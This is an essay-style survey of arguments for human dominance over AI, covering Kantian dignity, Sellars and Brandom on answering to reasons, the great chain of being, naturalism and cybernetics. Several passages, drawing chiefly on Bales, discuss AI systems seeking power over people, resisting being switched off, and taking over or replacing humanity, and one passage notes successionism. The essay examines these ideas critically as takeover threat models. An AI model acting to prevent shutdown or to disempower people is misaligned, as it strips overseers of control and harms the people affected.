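# Human dominance over artificial intelligence: normativity, naturalism and the "death of man"

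## What human dominance over machines means, and the argument for it

Human dominance over artificial intelligence is the idea that people stand above the machines they build and may rightly direct them. Many people take it for granted. Those who argue for it usually say that people and machines differ in kind, because a person can act for reasons and be right or wrong, whereas a machine does whatever its design and inputs cause it to do. The idea touches several older debates. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to follow a rule, and about whether people are anything more than complicated parts of nature. Metaphysicians and theologians long ranked all beings on a single ladder. Since the 1960s, readers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault have argued over his claim that "man" is a recent idea that may soon disappear. Writers on AI safety ask whether people will keep the ability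 to direct machines.

### Control, rank and authority

"Dominance" can mean control, authority or rank. Control is the ability to direct something, as when a babysitter picks up a four-year-old and carries her to bed. Authority is the right to direct it. The parents have given the babysitter that right over bedtime, and it holds even if the child keeps climbing out of bed. A burglar who locked the same child in her room would have control over her but no authority. Rank means standing above something in worth. The babysitter does not outrank the child, but most people would say that the child outranks the family dog, even though she cannot control it and nobody has put it in her charge.

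Describing control more precisely requires a distinction between "power over" and "power to", which the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) takes from the philosophy of power in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. A person who can switch a machine off or change its instructions has "power over" it. Engineers who make the machine more capable increase its "power to".

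Having power over someone does not necessarily wrong them. A basketball coach decides when players train and where they play, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over a person, so the term already implies control without authority. He does not settle exactly what makes such power illegitimate, but he thinks it matters whether the holder could use it against the other party's interests.

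The distinction exposes a gap in the common argument that AI systems will gain power, that whoever gains power takes it from somebody, and that people will therefore lose it. Domination always has a victim, but someone can gain "power to" without harming anyone, as when a researcher gets rich by curing her patients' cancer. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, that money and technology help with almost any goal, concerns only "power to". Bales concludes that the simple argument relies on two different meanings of "power".

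Bales then finds two better arguments. First, a system that pursues goals might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. This requires the system to be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to still need them or be threatened by them. Even then, trade might serve it better than force, because people under attack would fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Second, a system could take the resources people need to live well without giving anyone an order, which doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. This is a serious danger mainly if the system's goals are so large and long-term that it never has enough resources. Bales regards the case for expecting such goals as speculative and leaves the matter unsettled. Machines could therefore become far more capable than they are now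 while people kept control of them.

### Norms and nature

Normativity is the fact that some things can be correct or incorrect, justified or unjustified, and so can be demanded, criticized and excused. A pupil who writes that 7 + 5 = 13 has made a mistake. Her teacher can ask how she got there, require her to correct it, or excuse it if she was up all night. A puddle that freezes overnight has made no mistake, and asking it for reasons would be absurd. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the setting in which people justify and challenge what they say and do, and Robert Brandom later built on the idea.

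A faulty pocket calculator falls between the pupil and the puddle. If it displays 13, the answer is wrong by the standard of whoever is using it, but nobody expects the calculator to justify it. "Answering to norms" therefore has to mean something like being able to recognise a standard, give reasons under it, and accept that one fell short, as the pupil can. If it only meant being open to other people's assessment, the calculator would qualify too.

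Naturalism is the view that everything, including people, belongs to the one natural world that the sciences describe. Naturalists hold that thinking and choosing happen in living bodies, with nothing added from outside nature. They can still hold that promises are binding and that sums have right answers. But they cannot say that only machines are subject to causes, because the pupil's answer of "13" also had causes, in her neurons and her lack of sleep.

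Some writers think this outlook has already discredited the idea of human superiority. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, traces the history in a November 2023 Commonweal review of a book on the subject. David Hume described reason as little more than a servant of the passions, which people share with other animals. Darwin and his successors described the human species as one of many possible outcomes of a blind struggle. Pasquale says the result is a "posthumanist consensus" that "the human" no longer gives reliable guidance on what anyone ought to do. He does not welcome this consensus, and the history does not require anyone to accept it, because an unflattering account of reason's origins does not show that people fail to reason.

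### The ladder of beings

For some two thousand years, European thinkers saw rank as part of the structure of the universe. This picture is known as the great chain of being, and the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy used that name as the title of his 1936 study, *The Great Chain of Being*. Oderberg (2021), in *Restoring the hierarchy of being*, sets out the three principles that Lovejoy found in it. Plenitude means that every possible kind of thing exists. Continuity means that no gap separates one kind from the next. Gradation, the principle Oderberg most wants to revive, means that all things stand on one ladder according to their degree of perfection, with God at the top, followed by angels, human beings, other living things and, near the bottom, lifeless matter.

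Aristotle supplied a reason for the earthly part of this order, in that each kind of living thing has the powers of the kind below it and one more. Plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and human beings also reason.

The usual lists do not include machines. A clock would have to be listed with the minerals because it is lifeless, and the eighteenth-century naturalist Charles Bonnet ranked metals below both stones and salts on his ladder. A machine that could reason would fit badly anywhere, because it would have the ability that marks the human rung but lack the growth and perception that are supposed to lie beneath it.

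Recent writers have still found places for AI in the Great Chain of Being, but they disagree about where it belongs. Kathryn Hume, in an essay quoted at length in the blog post *AI yanks the chain (the Great chain of Being)* (2018), argues that most stories about the future of AI rest on the old hierarchy without admitting it. In these stories, single cells lead up through plants, animals and humans to a superintelligence, which ends up roughly where the angels used to be. *Embracing The New Natural*, a philosophical essay on science fiction film, describes the opposite habit of ranking non-human intelligence on a scale with human intelligence at the top. The essay's evidence is thin, chiefly the public reaction to a talking robot named Sophia, but the habit is easy to recognise. Pasquale jokes about a "Great Chain of Bing", after Microsoft's search engine, in which the computer stands over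 the coder and the coder over everyone else, so that some humans have risen along with the machine. Bales likewise mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that a group of people might use AI to disempower everyone else.

Most adherents of the traditional chain of being placed humans well below the top, where Pasquale's version has them. Alexander Pope imagined superior beings who looked at Isaac Newton much as people look at an ape, and the young Immanuel Kant supposed that creatures cleverer than humans lived on Jupiter and Saturn. The chain ranked people above animals and stones without ruling out that something might rank above people.

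### The argument in steps

Lord Bolingbroke, the English politician and essayist, complained in the eighteenth century about religious philosophers who boasted of reason as the gift that gives man "a pre-eminence and a right of command over his fellow creatures". He thought the pre-eminence real but very slight. The boast joins rank to authority in a single phrase, and the modern case for human dominance over AI follows the same path with machines in the place of animals:

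1. What answers to norms ranks above what is only subject to causes.
2. What ranks higher has rightful authority over what ranks lower.
3. Humans answer to norms and machines do not.

So humans have rightful authority over machines.

This argument is a reconstruction from steps that different people proposed, and someone who accepts one step may well reject another. Step 1 combines the old hierarchy, in which reason places human beings above other earthly things, with the contrast between reasons and causes that Sellars and Brandom drew. The contrast alone would not rank anything. Step 2 is what Bolingbroke's opponents claimed.

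Oderberg accepts a ladder but is wary of step 2. He argues that the great mistake of earlier believers was to confuse what a thing is with the role it occupies. In his example, a king and a serf share the nature of a rational animal, while kingship belongs to the office, and whether that office should exist is a matter for ethics and politics. The example concerns people ruling people, so it does not settle whether one kind of being may rule another. Even between different kinds, a high rank may bring duties rather than a licence to dominate. Pasquale notes that some readers of the chain took it to support man's dominion over the earth, while Catholic social thought, for instance in Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*, has emphasized a duty of stewardship.

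*From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, by the cognitive scientist Haselager (2024), comes close to defending step 3. He separates smartness, the ability to solve problems and find patterns, from understanding, the ability to grasp what a problem is about. Progress in one brings no progress in the other. He argues that language models have become much smarter but have made no progress in understanding, because they work on the form and frequency of words without access to their meaning. When he told a chatbot that he had lost control over his fingers, it suggested that he look for them on a hand. Both that conversation and his other main example, an answer from the language model GPT-3, date from 2020. Haselager expects such blunders to become rarer and rests his case on the mechanism behind them. He also grants that scientists may one day explain understanding and build it into a machine. On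 his view, then, step 3 is true of current machines but might not be true of all possible ones.

The conclusion follows from the three steps, provided that anything that does not answer to norms counts as "only subject to causes". The argument does not depend on whether people can control machines. They could lose every practical means of directing machines and still have the right to do so, just as the babysitter still has the right to direct a child who will not stay in bed. Proving that people have this right would therefore not keep anybody safe.

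"A hierarchy of normativity and naturalism" usually means a single ranking that puts the normative above the merely natural, and the numbered steps follow that reading. The lower rank holds things that are only natural, not naturalism itself, which is a view about the world. The phrase can also refer to two separate grounds for ranking people above machines. The first is that people set the norms and machines carry them out, and the second is that people have some natural superiority, of which intelligence is the usual example.

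The choice matters once a machine outperforms people. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program trained with human feedback. That earlier program had already beaten the best human players. Haselager takes this as a reason for modesty, since human genius may not count for much on a scale that includes more than humans. Such results count against human rank if it rests on intelligence, but not on the one-ladder view, because a machine might play perfect Go and still not be answerable to any norm.

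### Where human-like machines put pressure on the argument

That dismissal becomes harder to sustain as machines come to do what people do when they answer to norms: give reasons for what they say, admit an error when someone points it out, and refuse a request and explain why. If a machine does all this in the full sense, step 3 is false of that machine. The argument then gives people no authority over it, and they would need another basis for authority, such as having made it or being liable for what it does. The argument gives the machine no authority over people either, since both now have the same standing. But if answering to norms comes in degrees, and a machine does it better than we do, steps 1 and 2 begin to favour the machine. Accepting that result would bring someone close to successionism, the view that it would be good or right for sufficiently advanced AI to take humanity's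 place.

Naturalism also challenges this step. If people are wholly part of the causal order and still answer to norms, then being part of that order does not by itself disqualify a machine from answering to them.

Worry about human-like machines often conflates three losses that can occur separately: the loss of rank, of control, and of the concept of "man". People would lose their rank if something else turned out to be worth as much as they are or more, but they might still run everything as before. In Foucault's sense, "man" is a figure of modern thought, both the subject that knows and an object that is known. Its disappearance would change how people think about themselves without killing anyone. According to Pasquale, the thinkers who weakened "the human" as a guide to conduct included Hume and Darwin, who were not responding to thinking machines.

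Replacement is different again, and it can mean that machines take over people's roles, take their power or exist in their place. Bales has two terms for the loss of power besides domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life for themselves, including their ability to secure food, shelter and friendship. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He treats extinction separately, although it would almost certainly cause disenfranchisement. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and decide what happens in it. Humanity has then lost influence over most of what civilisation does, but its worth relative to the machines has not changed.

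## Normativity: people answer to reasons, machines only to causes

Step 3 of the argument is that humans answer to norms and machines do not. The philosophers who did most to develop the idea behind it wrote mainly about people. Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that rational beings can act on principles, and that this gives them a worth nothing else has. Sellars and Brandom later explained what it takes to make a claim rather than just produce the right noise at the right moment.

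### Acting on the idea of a law

Kant wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* in 1785 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. If two cars stop at a red light, one because its driver saw the light and braked and the other because it ran out of petrol, both stop where the traffic rules require, but only the driver who braked was following the rules.

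People differ from machines in acting on an idea of the rule, not in being able to break it. Kant held that a perfectly good will, such as God's, would never be tempted to do wrong, so the word "ought" would be out of place. Such a will would still act on its idea of the good. A calculator that never made a mistake would be different, because it has no idea of arithmetic to act on.

Acting morally takes more than following a rule. A shop assistant who gives the right change only because her manager is watching may well keep the money when he leaves. Kant therefore thought that a morally good action must conform to the moral law and also be done for its sake. He distinguished categorical imperatives, the moral commands that bind people whatever they want, from imperatives of skill, which tell people how to get what they happen to want. A doctor's method for curing a patient and a poisoner's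 method for killing him are equally good as methods. A satnav's directions are also of this kind, since they give the quickest route to the bank whether the driver wants to pay in a cheque or rob it.

Kant thought that beings capable of morality have a special kind of worth, which he called dignity. In a passage McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant contrasts dignity with price. Something that serves common needs, such as a loaf of bread, has a market price, and something that only suits a taste, such as a signed football shirt, has a "fancy price". People can swap either for something of equal value. Whatever is an end in itself has dignity, and nothing can replace it. A hospital can replace an old scanner with a better one and lose nothing, but if it let a patient die because the next one would pay more, it would be treating her as though she had a price. Kant calls rational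 beings persons and beings without reason things, which people may use merely as means.

Kant's criterion was rationality, not membership of the human species. He says the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, and he warns against basing morality on the peculiarities of human nature. He did not discuss manufactured beings, but his criterion includes no condition about how a being came to exist.

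### A thermostat, a parrot and a child

Sellars made a similar distinction about knowledge in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. If following a rule only meant behaving in a regular pattern, he observed, lightning and thunder would follow a rule. To follow a rule, a person must act because she knows or believes that the situation calls for it.

Suppose it starts to rain on a cool afternoon. The house gets colder, and a thermostat turns on the heating. A parrot squawks "It's raining", as its owner trained it to do whenever drops run down the window. A six-year-old girl looks out and says the same words. All three have responded to the rain, and may do so reliably.

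The example adapts one from Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, in which a parrot says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom argues that observation requires two abilities. The first is responding reliably to differences in the surroundings, which thermostats, land mines and even rusting iron can do. The second is making a move in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot does not make such a move, because it does not treat its words as following from anything, supporting anything or ruling anything out.

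By saying that it is raining, the girl commits herself to water falling from the sky and to the washing on the line getting wet, which means she becomes responsible for those claims too. If she then tells her brother that his bike will stay dry on the lawn, he can point out that she has contradicted herself. Her father can ask how she knows it is raining, and she can answer that she saw drops on the window. If he replies that the neighbour's sprinkler has been hitting the glass, she loses her entitlement to the claim, or her right to make it, and she should withdraw it or find a better reason. Brandom (2018) describes claiming as using one's own authority to make oneself responsible, with an entitlement that can always be challenged.

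Once she knows about the sprinkler, she can also say "It looks like rain" without claiming that it is raining. Brandom explains this with Sellars's story of John, a shop assistant who finds that the new electric lights make blue ties look green to him. John still feels inclined to call the ties green, but he learns to say that they "look green", which expresses the inclination without making the claim. The parrot could learn to make the sounds "looks like rain", but it makes no claims and so has none to withhold.

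A reliable parrot might still be useful, since its owner could hear it from the next room and take an umbrella. Sellars accepted that such reliability gives a report some authority, but he argued that the report amounts to knowledge only if the speaker recognises that authority. The girl has to know that she is a good judge of rain when she can see clearly. To call something knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

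This seems to make learning impossible. If she must know that her reports are reliable before she can know that it is raining, and she can learn that they are reliable only from earlier observations, she could never have made a first observation. Sellars replied that her earliest reports need not have been knowledge when she made them. They may have been verbal habits, much like the parrot's, as long as she can now remember those occasions and use them as evidence. On this account, every speaker starts out as something like a parrot, so a history of drilled responses does not by itself exclude anything from the space of reasons.

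### Lo Presti on the threat from autonomous machines

Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, uses these ideas to ask whether autonomous machines would make people less special. He thinks the answer depends on which of two views of human intelligence we accept.

In the picture Lo Presti calls common empiricism, intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns in sensory experience. Someone who has often seen dark clouds before rain learns to expect rain when the sky darkens. She can also use a word to stand for the pattern, which lets her plan for rain while the sun is shining. Pigeons do simpler versions of this. Lo Presti sees an advantage in this picture because it explains human intelligence as a product of evolution, without appealing to a soul.

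The rival picture, normative rationalism, comes from Sellars and Brandom. On this view, a being thinks and acts only if it can take responsibility for what it says and does, and can hold others responsible too. Brains matter here as muscles matter to waving goodbye. Nobody could wave without muscles, but nothing in the muscles makes the movement a goodbye. Lo Presti adds that people are committed to whatever follows from their claims by their community's standards, whether or not they know it or like it. Nobody keeps track of all these consequences, but a person who says it is raining in Rio and sees no need for a reason, such as being there or having heard a forecast, does not count as believing it.

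He then defines two grades of autonomous AI, both of them artefacts that can act successfully to reach a goal. A lower-grade machine chooses its own means to a goal that somebody else has set, while a higher-grade machine can also choose its goals. He illustrates them with characters from the television series *Westworld*, set in a theme park staffed by androids. Teddy acts out the love story his makers wrote for him. Dolores decides that playing a charming lady in a Western is not her goal and sets out to free the other androids from the humans.

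Such machines could injure or kill people, or clash with human ways of life, by which Lo Presti means the standards people work out together for telling right from wrong. But he is mainly interested in whether they would reduce the value that people thought belonged only to human life. If common empiricism is right, Dolores has everything essential to human intelligence, and people have no principled reason to prefer their own goals to hers. If normative rationalism is right, she is closer to an enormously improved photocell. She detects patterns and calculates probabilities but has no concepts, because she does not take part in holding herself and others to shared standards.

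Lo Presti concludes that AI threatens a way of thinking about human beings rather than human value itself. People who believe they are special because they process information well will feel diminished by a machine that does it better, while those who believe mutual responsibility sets humans apart have no reason to.

That conclusion is conditional. Lo Presti acknowledges that he has not argued against the empiricist picture, so anyone who accepts it can regard the threat to human value as real. The conclusion also doesn't make anyone safer, since a machine does not need concepts to hurt people. His remedy for dangerous machines of the lower grade is to switch them off but, as Bales pointed out, a system pursuing a goal might try to stop people from doing that.

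His account of the higher grade is also inconsistent. While discussing Dolores, he says that neither grade of machine thinks or reasons as normative rationalism understands those terms. Later he describes machines of her grade as able to weigh, criticise and defend reasons, and suggests that people could therefore argue with them instead of switching them off. A machine could choose a goal without being able to defend it. A thermostat that selected its own target temperature, for example, could not explain why 19 degrees was better than 21. The more hopeful prediction, that machines may become less threatening as they advance, depends on their becoming able to reason about their goals as well as choose them.

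### Machines that might qualify

Lo Presti admits that his argument only postpones the problem. An AI could in principle enter the space of reasons, as could a dolphin or a Martian, Sellars's two examples. Sellars thought that to see something as a person, whatever it is made of, is to see it as an actual or potential member of a community whose members think of themselves as "we".

Lo Presti's condition for entry is demanding because AIs would have to recognise shared norms as binding on one another, and people could not do this for them. Someone who treats her cat as an equal does not make it answerable to human standards, and the cat will suffer if she punishes it for breaking them. He also argues that people could build machines with the necessary abilities but could not create a community of machines from outside, because its norms would then be imposed.

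The point about cats is persuasive, but the point about imposed norms is too broad, because it also applies to children, who do not found their own community. Adults correct them, ask them for reasons and hold them to promises before they fully understand what a promise is. In this way children acquire what the philosopher John McDowell calls a second nature. If norms that come from outside can become a child's own, Lo Presti needs a further reason why a machine could not come to accept human norms in the same way.

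Brandom's account also leaves room for machines to understand claims. He describes the girl's understanding of "It's raining" as a practical ability to tell what follows from the claim, what would support it and what would rule it out. Researchers can test how well current machines do this. A system trained only on text would still fall short, since Brandom also holds that reasoning is empty without a link to responses to the world. But only particular designs have this limitation, and adding a camera might remove it.

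A common objection is that a machine only carries out its program. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains this objection by distinguishing an autonomous being, which gives itself the laws it acts on, from an automaton, which makes the movements somebody else has programmed. She thinks the boundary is fluid, because learning algorithms work quite independently of their programmers. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the fact that no programmer wrote a rule doesn't show that the machine adopted it as a rule. Spiegel sees no evidence that any existing AI is autonomous in the sense of being responsible for what it does.

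Good behaviour would not show that a machine acts for reasons. An honest shop assistant and one who only fears her manager both give the correct change, and a machine might do so for no reason at all. But people also have to judge each other's motives, and they can usually do so by asking questions and seeing how someone behaves when dishonesty would benefit them. A Kantian who rejected such evidence for machines would have to explain why it counts for people.

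Step 3 is therefore at most a claim about the machines that exist now. Haselager reached a similar position by considering the limits of current language models. The philosophers of normativity reach it without predicting anything about technology, because they specify what a being must be able to do but not which beings can do it.

### Humans who do not meet the standard

Some humans also fail to meet this standard. A newborn baby cannot give reasons or accept that it has made a mistake, and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to. If answering to norms is what gives humans their rank, these humans lack it, which very few people are willing to accept. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. Spiegel notes that infants and complex sentient animals are commonly seen as having intentions without being moral agents, and suggests that artificial agents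 might have a similar status.

Changing the standard does not easily solve the problem. Sellars's version requires a speaker to know that her own reports are reliable, which the six-year-old at the window might not manage. A looser version that clearly included her would also be easier for a machine to meet. No version that requires giving reasons will include a newborn.

Infants seem the easier case, because most of them will learn to give reasons, and Sellars counted potential members of the community as persons. Kant went further in his lectures on anthropology, claiming that a human being who cannot yet say "I" already has it in thought. That is hard to believe of a newborn. Sellars's appeal to potential is more plausible, but it does not help an adult whose disability is permanent. It would also seem to include an unfinished machine that was going to become a reasoner.

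Another reply appeals to the kind of being someone is. The Nathaniel Centre's *Immanuel Kant on Dignity* argues that people share equal dignity because each has a free and rational nature and could act from it, though nothing guarantees that any of them will. This works well for a person who can reason but behaves badly. But for someone who has never been able to reason, "could" has to mean that beings of her kind normally can.

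Critics ask why an individual should inherit the status of her kind, since a woman from a family of doctors may not write prescriptions unless she is qualified herself. Defenders can answer that a species is not like a family. Blindness is a misfortune for a human being but not for a stone, because sight belongs to human nature, and someone who cannot reason has likewise lost or missed something that belonged to her as a human. This answer has some force, but it changes the argument by basing her rank on membership of a species, which Kant refused to make the foundation of morality. It also does not exclude machines, because it only extends the standing of reasoners to other members of their kind, and a machine that could reason would have that standing in its own right.

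One reply appeals to social recognition, or how people treat one another. Parents talk to a baby as someone who will one day answer. Relatives of a disabled man include him in family decisions, speak up for his interests and object when a stranger ignores him. On this view, he belongs to the community because its members treat him as one of them.

But Lo Presti denies that one-sided recognition can make a being answerable, which is why the beloved cat does not qualify. If it were enough, pets and popular chatbots could become answerable, and people could stop being answerable when a community rejected them. He suggests that in many of the darker periods of history, people may have defined the ability to reason in ways that let them treat others as "mere" animals.

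The best solution is to distinguish being answerable from being owed something. A baby cannot be blamed for crying at night, but it is still wrong to hurt it for crying. Lo Presti himself makes this distinction when he says that people arguably ought to respect a sentient AI's right not to be harmed, even if it cannot reason. The distinction protects humans who fall short of the standard, but it weakens the argument for human dominance, because if beings can matter without answering to norms, then answering to norms is not the only source of worth.

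### From a difference in kind to a rank

A weather forecast can be correct or incorrect, unlike a waterfall, but this difference in kind doesn't make the forecast worth more. Answering to norms also exposes a being to blame, so a burglar can be guilty in a way that a storm that does ten times the damage cannot. Kant observed that self-control and a cool head, though admirable in a good person, make a villain more dangerous and more abominable.

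Brandom groups the parrot with the thermostat rather than the child, because the parrot's sentience makes no difference for his purposes. Someone who thinks the capacity to suffer matters most would group the parrot with the child. The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Agata Sagan take this approach to robots when they ask what would follow if robots became complex enough to have feelings. Both groupings describe real differences, but claiming that either one measures worth requires a further premise.

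Kant argued for such a premise. He held that the things people want are valuable only because somebody wants them. If all value depended on wants, no command could bind everyone regardless of what they wanted, so something must have value in itself. Every rational being, he argued, necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, on grounds that hold equally for every other rational being. At this point in the book he presents the equal standing of other rational beings as a postulate and promises the grounds for it in the final section.

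A sceptic can accept that rational beings confer value and still deny that this makes them more valuable. A dog show judge awards ribbons without earning one herself. A Kantian would reply that the judge applies standards she did not create, whereas rational beings are the source of everything else's value, and that source cannot depend on anything further for its own worth. The argument still depends on its first assumption, that some command binds everyone unconditionally. Someone who doubts this can accept everything Sellars and Brandom wrote about the child and the parrot.

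Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that Kant's term "dignity" names a status rather than an amount of value. In Kant's ethics, a person should act only on principles that everyone could adopt, and Bader says that humanity has dignity because it makes someone part of that "everyone". On this reading, a thermostat is outside that group, rather than lower than a child on a scale of value. People may still use it merely as a means, though whether this permission amounts to a right to rule depends on step 2.

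Other writers assert the ranking directly. In *AI Machines*, published in First Things, Wesley J. Smith, who works on human exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute, writes that there is "a proper hierarchy of moral worth, and humans are at the apex". His reasons are that humans are moral by nature and have free will, while AI systems are slaves to their algorithms and could never have souls. If true, these claims would show that people differ from machines. The hierarchy is a further claim, and he does not derive it from those differences.

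Smith also fears that granting moral standing to machines would stop people from seeing human value as intrinsic or unique. But value can be intrinsic without being unique. If a machine turned out to have dignity, human dignity would no longer be unique, but it would still be intrinsic, just as the birth of a second child does not reduce the first child's worth.

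## Naturalism: people are also part of the causal order

People could lose their special standing through either of two ideas that Larrivee (2021), in *Values Evolution in Human Machine Relations*, finds in current debates. Engineers who build talking, gesturing robots invite people to see machines as human, and neuroscientists who describe thinking as computation invite people to see themselves as machines. The second idea does not depend on advanced AI, since philosophers were already arguing about it in the eighteenth century, when clocks were the most impressive machines.

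### From clockwork to the logical neuron

René Descartes described animals as machines but exempted people because he believed they also had an immaterial soul. In *Machine Man* (1747), the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped this exemption, explaining body and mind in purely material terms and treating thought as the work of the brain alone. He pointed out that opium and coffee affect the mind as well as the body, which would be strange if thinking happened somewhere the drugs could not reach. He still ranked people above animals, comparing a person to an astronomical clock and an ape to a watch, which has the same kind of parts but fewer of them.

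Darwin made a similar comparison with much better evidence. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he argued that the mental difference between people and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree and not of kind. This challenges step 3 of the argument for human dominance, which needs a difference in kind. Step 3 could still be true, because a gradual process can produce a sharp difference, as when water slowly warms and then boils. But anyone who believes in such a difference now has to say where it lies, since they can no longer appeal to a separate origin for people.

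In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, described how brain cells might carry out logic. Their model neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if, at the previous tick, the number of excitatory inputs firing reached its threshold and no inhibitory input was firing.

Suppose one cell fires when rain hits the window, another fires when there is washing on the line, and both send excitatory signals to an alarm cell. If the alarm cell has a threshold of two, it fires only when there is rain and washing. If it has a threshold of one, it fires when there is rain or washing. If the threshold is one and the rain signal is inhibitory, it fires when there is washing and no rain. Logicians can build every statement of basic logic from "and", "or" and "not", so a large enough network of these cells can compute any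 such statement.

McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a physical mechanism could do logic, but not that brains do it this way. At a symposium in 1948, the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley objected that real neurons are constantly active, not idle until a signal arrives. His colleague Ralph Gerard thought the model neglected chemicals and hormones. The general idea spread anyway. Larrivee quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that La Mettrie's doctrine perhaps had more defenders than before, especially in the form of "the thesis that man is a computer".

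### How a model of the mind became the mind

At the Macy conferences, held between 1946 and 1953, McCulloch met regularly with a group that included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Wiener named their field cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote a history of the conferences, argues in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, that cybernetics aimed to mechanize the mind rather than humanize the machine. He imagines a cybernetician answering someone who asks whether a machine could ever think: "Madame, you pride yourself so on thinking. And yet, you are only a machine!"

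Dupuy traces the change partly to an ambiguity in the word "model". A model railway is a copy of a railway, but an artist's model is the original that the artist copies. In a passage that Vilalta quotes in *Modelizando a cognição*, Dupuy observes that a scientific model begins as a human imitation of nature, but the scientist soon takes it as the "model".

A model of this kind keeps the relations between parts and ignores what the parts are. The same equations can therefore describe water in pipes and current in wires. McCulloch and Pitts kept the neurons' pattern of firing and left out nearly everything else about them. If a mind consists only of such a pattern, anything with the same pattern has a mind, and a good enough model of thinking is a case of thinking.

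Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a model of thinking would itself think. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of addition does add. The cyberneticians assumed that thinking was like addition. Dupuy believes they were wrong. He also thinks biologists were wrong to describe the genome as a computer program, though he notes that this metaphor still had large technological consequences. In *The Future of AI Extinction or Death of the Human?*, Pellecchia later took from Dupuy the idea that model-making is the core of AI.

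Cybernetics seemed to both raise and lower the status of people. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger saw it as the height of human mastery, because its practitioners calculate in order to govern. Dupuy thinks he was partly right. Scientists who treat the mind as an artefact can hope to redesign it, which is more power than any earlier psychology offered. But they are people too, so they have also turned themselves into objects that somebody could reshape. Dupuy asks in whose name they would use their power, since they have described meaning and choice as mere appearances. They would need norms more than ever, but would have rejected any grounds for them.

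Dupuy's paradox is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the mechanical description is the whole truth about people, but a naturalist need not think so. A surgeon can treat a colleague as a set of organs during an operation and argue with him about politics a month later, without being mistaken either time. The paradox arises only if being a mechanism rules out having reasons, which is the point in dispute.

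Dupuy's worry about control does not depend on the paradox. Wiener wanted to design and steer systems, whereas von Neumann was interested in systems that organise themselves. Dupuy argues that engineers who pursue self-organisation count their work a success only if the result surprises them. They would then be deliberately giving up control of what they make.

Other critics are more concerned with habits than with theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Gabriel Azaïs worries less about humanlike robots than about an impoverished picture of human beings, which encourages people to behave like machines. Debora Tonelli (2026) likewise warns in *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning* that people may adapt themselves to work like their devices. An example would be a call-centre worker who must follow a script and finish each call in four minutes. Her employer may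 find her easy to replace, but only because he has already removed most of the judgement from her job.

### Freud's three blows and the proposed fourth

Sigmund Freud thought that people resisted such discoveries because they wounded human self-love. In a 1917 essay, published in English as *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920), he described three of these blows from science. Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow by removing the earth from the center of the universe. People had taken that position as a sign of the earth's dominance, which suited their inclination to feel like lords of the world. Darwin and his collaborators dealt the biological blow by placing human beings among the animals. The psychological blow came from Freud's own work, and he considered it the most painful. He argued that much of mental life is unconscious, so the conscious self is "not master in its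 own house". He compared the conscious self to an absolute ruler who listens to his highest officials and never goes down to hear the people.

The Copernican blow should have hurt less than it did, since a capital city is no less important when a surveyor finds that it isn't in the middle of the country. Freud's blow bears more directly on the argument for human dominance. If people often don't know why they act, the reasons they give may be stories they make up afterwards. A man who says he criticised a colleague's report because of its errors may really have envied her promotion. But he can come to see this, admit it and read the report again. To answer to norms, people must be able to correct their reasons, but they don't have to know them perfectly from the start. Freud's treatment relied on patients being able to make such corrections.

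Freud also wrote that people first achieved a dominating position over animals and only then began to "place a gulf" between animal nature and their own, denying animals reason and claiming an immortal soul for themselves. Children, he added, see no such gulf and are not surprised when animals talk in fairy tales. If he was right, people looked for a claim to higher rank only after they had control. The claim may still be true, but this order of events is a reason to check it.

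Several writers now propose AI as a fourth blow. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr, in an article for ERCIM News, call it a potential "metaphysical humiliation", because it could end humanity's exclusive claims to intelligence, freedom and moral standing. On intelligence, they cite the success of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. On freedom, they argue that a conscious AI would be "condemned to be free", as Jean-Paul Sartre said of human beings, and would have to decide what to make of itself. On moral standing, they mention that Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, though a government's decision is very weak evidence about the robot itself. They accept that AI still lacks subjective experience in the human sense and leave open whether the fourth humiliation will happen.

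Benjamin Bratton is more confident in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*. He calls AI a "Copernican Trauma in the making" because it reveals that intelligence isn't unique to people and differs from how it feels from the inside. He sorts Western reactions to AI into the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance.

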